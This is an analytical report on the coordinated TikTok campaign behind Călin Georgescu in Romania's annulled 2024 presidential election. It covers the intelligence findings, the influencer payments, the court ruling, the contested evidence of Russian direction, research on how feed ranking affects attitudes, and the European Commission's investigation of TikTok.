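Recorder, a Romanian news outlet, tried the method on TikTok. A few thousand fake accounts gave one account a million views and thousands of comments, and the recommender soon suggested the account to real users. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the Pravda network, describes the test in its analysis of the Romanian campaign, *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025). Viginum concluded that such manipulation would be easy to repeat in France.

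### Instructions on Telegram

President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence papers on the election on 4 December 2024. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes a Telegram channel called "Propagator" that told Georgescu's supporters which videos to post and which hashtags and emoji to add. The channel also taught them to record and alter existing videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok's rules keep unaltered copies out of the "For You" feed.

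Supporters also posted comments under popular videos, including those of rival candidates. Viginum thinks repeating Georgescu's name alongside particular keywords made the recommender treat him as a rising topic and show videos about him to people who had been watching something else. Views of the hashtag #calingeorgescu reached 73.2 million in seven days. That would be about eight views for each of Romania's almost 9 million TikTok users if all the views came from Romania, though many were presumably repeat views by supporters or the coordinated accounts.

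It is much harder to say how many accounts took part:

| Who gave the figure | What it counts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian Intelligence Service | Accounts "directly associated" with the campaign | 25,000 |
| TikTok, November 2024 | Accounts that put the hashtag #CG11 on every video | 1,183 |
| TikTok, November 2024 | Accounts within that group that someone created and used only to promote Georgescu | 76 |
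| TikTok, November 2024 | Accounts that posted his name with a set string of emoji | 83 |
| TikTok, later | Fake accounts promoting mainly another party, AUR, and Georgescu "to a lesser extent" | 27,199 |

The best-known figure is 25,000 accounts, but the intelligence note does not explain how the service linked them to the campaign. TikTok told the Romanian authorities that the other accounts using #CG11 belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. The 83 emoji accounts left only 2,912 comments, and Georgescu's official account posted 23% of them. The much larger network that TikTok reported later is closer in size to the intelligence service's figure, but it mainly benefited the nationalist AUR, and there is no public evidence that the two counts include the same accounts.

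The intelligence service also flagged 797 accounts that dated from 2016 and were barely active until 11 November 2024. TikTok did not exist under that name in 2016, which Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a sceptical opinion piece, raises as an objection. But TikTok absorbed the accounts of an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018, so the accounts could date from 2016. According to Viginum's summary of the intelligence, each account connected from its own internet address, which made it impossible to trace them to one network. Careful operators would arrange this, but thousands of volunteers using their own phones would produce the same pattern.

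The Telegram channel had only 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most joined after Georgescu had won the first round.

### Influencers who named no candidate

More than 100 TikTok influencers, who mostly covered subjects such as fashion and entertainment, took part in the campaign without realising it. FameUp, a Romanian website that connects advertisers with influencers, offered them money to encourage people to vote and to describe the qualities of an ideal president, without naming anyone. They added hashtags such as #EchilibruSiVerticalitate ("balance and integrity"). Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with claims that Georgescu was the person described. Romania's interior ministry said the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place among TikTok's trends worldwide.

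The influencers' part was cheap. The ministry reported a rate of about €78 for every 20,000 followers, and the influencers had more than 8 million active followers between them:

cost of one post by each influencer = 8,000,000 ÷ 20,000 × €78 ≈ €31,000

Most of the posts were not marked as paid, which broke Romanian law and TikTok's ban on political advertising. Other payments went to influencers who supported Georgescu openly. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who had worked in cryptocurrency, gave $381,000 through the app's donation system in the month before the vote. Prosecutors later charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to VSquare, a Central European investigative news site. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero.

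TikTok may also have helped Georgescu by accident. The intelligence service says his videos carried no label identifying them as a candidate's, so TikTok spread them as entertainment while filtering his rivals' labelled posts. TikTok replied that it was "categorically false" to claim it had treated his account differently, and told the European Parliament that labelling was the author's job. An official order of 20 November required the removal of his unlabelled material. TikTok said it had blocked the posts in Romania by 22 November, but the intelligence service says it found them still available on election day. If the service is right, part of his advantage came from a missing label and slow enforcement, which better detection of fake accounts would not have fixed.

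### The annulment

The Constitutional Court (Curtea Constituțională a României) had validated the first round on 2 December. On 6 December, two days after the papers became public and with second-round voting already under way, it unanimously cancelled the whole election. In *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024*, the court held that one candidate had received aggressive promotion that evaded electoral law and abused platforms' algorithms. It also found that his zero budget contradicted the intelligence notes and that the unequal exposure had harmed the other candidates.

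The ruling relies on the declassified notes for its facts. It does not estimate how many votes were affected or name Russia. Some later accounts, including Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*, wrongly attribute the decision to a finding of foreign interference. The court said only that a state has to keep foreign and private actors from running disinformation campaigns in elections, and its findings against the candidate concern promotion, labelling and money.

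Those findings are easier to defend than a claim about Russia would have been. But cancelling an election is an extreme remedy. *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), an article on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, called the decision "deeply concerning", partly because the same court had declined to annul the vote four days earlier. A breach of campaign finance law does not by itself show that the breach changed the result.

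### The case for and against Russian direction

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) makes the main allegation, that a "state actor" coordinated the accounts, but does not name the state. The same list of findings mentions a very good digital marketing company, says the campaign did not use bot farms on the platform, and reports TikTok's view that the accounts were "coordinated volunteers". A state could have directed a marketing company that organised volunteers, but the note gives no evidence that this happened.

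The second note also covers more than 85,000 cyber attacks on election computers, launched from systems in over 33 countries. Stolen passwords for election websites appeared on cybercrime platforms of Russian origin. The service judged that the attacker had the resources of a state, but said it had no clear data on who the attacker was or whether the attacks had affected the election. Even if Russia was behind the attacks, somebody else could have run the TikTok campaign.

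Other evidence is circumstantial. TikTok told the authorities that a network linked to the Russian state outlet Sputnik had targeted users in Romania and Moldova. Romania's foreign intelligence service noted that operations connected with the war in Ukraine and with Moldova's 2024 elections had used similar methods. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* cites Politico's reading that the papers strongly suggest, without directly stating, that Russia tried to swing the election. In December 2025 the head of a parliamentary defence committee said that state and non-state actors had interfered in a candidate's favour. *Parliament/CSAT 2024 activity report analysed in defence committees* (Năstase, 2025), which reports his remarks, adds no new evidence.

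Nobody has identified the client behind FA Agency, a supposedly South African company that offered influencers €1,000 a video. The French newspaper Le Monde found that it was a front for the Polish branch of a firm that markets online casinos, and Viginum found technical links to Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising agency. Zlodei's director has publicly supported Ukraine against Russia, but this does not rule out a Russian client, because a front company can work for anyone. Viginum concluded in February 2025 that the sponsor remained unknown.

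A domestic party may have paid for the influencers. In December 2024 Snoop, a Romanian investigative news site, reported that the tax authority had traced the #EchilibruSiVerticalitate campaign to the National Liberal Party, which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own presidential candidate. The party denied paying to promote Georgescu and said it had ordered a general campaign about voting. Viginum's account is consistent with this. The influencers did not name a candidate and commenters named Georgescu, so one group could have paid for the videos while another used them to promote him. FameUp, however, named its clients as Progresia and Fundament, and Viginum could find no public information about either.

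Brussels Signal argues that the declassified papers provide no real basis for talk of a Russian attack. This is roughly right about the TikTok campaign, but its claim that the papers contain no suggestion of foreign funding is too strong, given the offers from FA Agency. Romania may hold better evidence that it has not published. On the public record, Russian direction is plausible but unproven.

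### Experiments on feed ranking

Even a complete account of who ran the campaign would not show whether it changed anyone's vote. Two recent experiments show that changing how a feed is ranked can change political attitudes, at least on X (formerly Twitter).

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, the extension moved those posts down some participants' feeds and up others', and left the feeds of control groups unchanged. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale,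 and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers estimate that it equals roughly three years of change in the United States as a whole.

A second, larger and longer experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalty did not change measurably.

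Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. A likely reason is that the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. If coordinated accounts persuade someone to follow a candidate, removing those accounts later may likewise not undo the effect.

Both experiments support causal claims because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, but neither measured votes. The experiments also changed the ranking of a whole feed or a whole class of posts for everyone in a group, whereas a coordinated campaign has to compete for a few places in each feed, and some people will never see it.

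### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The best-known study of an actual foreign influence campaign found no measurable relationship between exposure to its posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) examined the posts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on Twitter before the 2016 presidential election. They surveyed about 1,500 American users more than once during the election campaign and checked which Russian posts could have appeared in their feeds.

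Very uneven exposure helps to explain this. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, which was concentrated among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. People also saw far more content from ordinary news outlets and politicians. However, the study was not an experiment, and a survey of 1,500 people could miss a small effect that would still matter in a close election. It also did not cover Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked.

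Romania's election differed from the 2016 U.S. election in ways that could make manipulation more effective. American voters already knew of Trump and Hillary Clinton, so a few extra posts about them added little. Georgescu was almost unknown a month before the vote, and people had to hear of him before they could choose him. The Russian accounts on Twitter mostly depended on people following them or sharing their posts, while Georgescu's supporters aimed to get him recommended to strangers. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) argues that TikTok's recommender has far more control over what people watch than those of other social media. The experiments on X may therefore understate what is possible on TikTok, or they may not apply at all, because a person can swipe past an unwanted video in a second.

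### One in six of his votes

Polls put Georgescu below 1% in early November, at 6.2% in the middle of the month and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, and he received 22.94% of the vote. The Romanian Intelligence Service attributes his rise to the TikTok campaign, which grew at the same time, but the timing alone does not show that the campaign caused it. Real enthusiasm would also have produced more views, more volunteers and better polls. The last poll was 12 points below his result, so the polls may have undercounted his supporters from the start.

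He did not need all of those votes to reach the second round. The top two candidates qualified, and the third, Marcel Ciolacu, received 19.15% of about 9.24 million votes:

votes above third place = (22.94% − 19.15%) × 9.24 million ≈ 350,000

Georgescu would have been eliminated if about one in six of his 2.1 million voters had stayed at home. The campaign could therefore have changed the outcome by winning him about a sixth of his votes, which is much easier than making an unknown man popular. However, there is no measurement showing that it did so. Viginum cautions that a candidate's excessive visibility online is not enough to explain a vote for him.

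The rerun in May 2025 suggests that much of Georgescu's support was real. The authorities had barred him from standing, and TikTok was under close scrutiny, though in five weeks Democracy Reporting International still found 323 suspicious accounts impersonating candidates or parties. George Simion, the AUR leader and an ally of Georgescu, won the first round with about 41% of the vote but lost the second to Nicușor Dan. Many Romanian voters evidently wanted a nationalist outsider. But the annulment had angered some of them, and the 2024 campaign may have won over others, so the rerun cannot show how Georgescu would have done without TikTok.

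### The Commission's unfinished investigation

TikTok has data on who saw which videos, when, and what role the coordinated accounts played in the ranking, which could settle part of the question. An investigator could rerun the ranking without those accounts' likes and comments and count how many people would still have seen Georgescu. Linking exposure to votes would be harder because ballots are secret, but surveys or local results could help.

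The European Commission ordered TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve data on election risks, and opened formal proceedings 12 days later. The proceedings cover manipulation of the recommender and TikTok's policies on political advertising and paid political content (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The legal question is whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced these risks, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. The Commission can answer it without deciding who ran the campaign or whether the campaign changed the election result.

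The Commission's investigation was still open in October 2026. According to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting information from TikTok and was now also drawing on evidence from later European elections. The law sets no deadline for the investigation. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December.

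TikTok says it applied its election rules rigorously. It told the European Parliament in December 2024 that it had removed two "very small" influence networks aimed at Romania. In an April 2025 report, it counted six networks for the year and said it had removed more than 5,500 items of election content since late October, according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*. These figures show that TikTok was looking for manipulation, but they do not measure how much it missed.

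Romania also acted late. *România a cerut târziu reuniune cu giganții IT, prin intermediul CE* (Lefterescu, 2026) reports that Slovakia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Austria arranged meetings with the big platforms before their 2024 elections. Romania asked for one on 26 November, two days after the first round.

The Commission's separate mental health case could affect the recommender before the election case does. In it, the Commission has suggested that TikTok stop using watch time to choose videos. In the invented example, 100 coordinated accounts raised a video's score about sixfold. Without watch time in the formula, they would raise it about fourteenfold, because likes and comments would determine the whole score. TikTok could avoid this by giving more weight to the interests that users state, as the Commission also recommends, because strangers' accounts cannot easily fake them.
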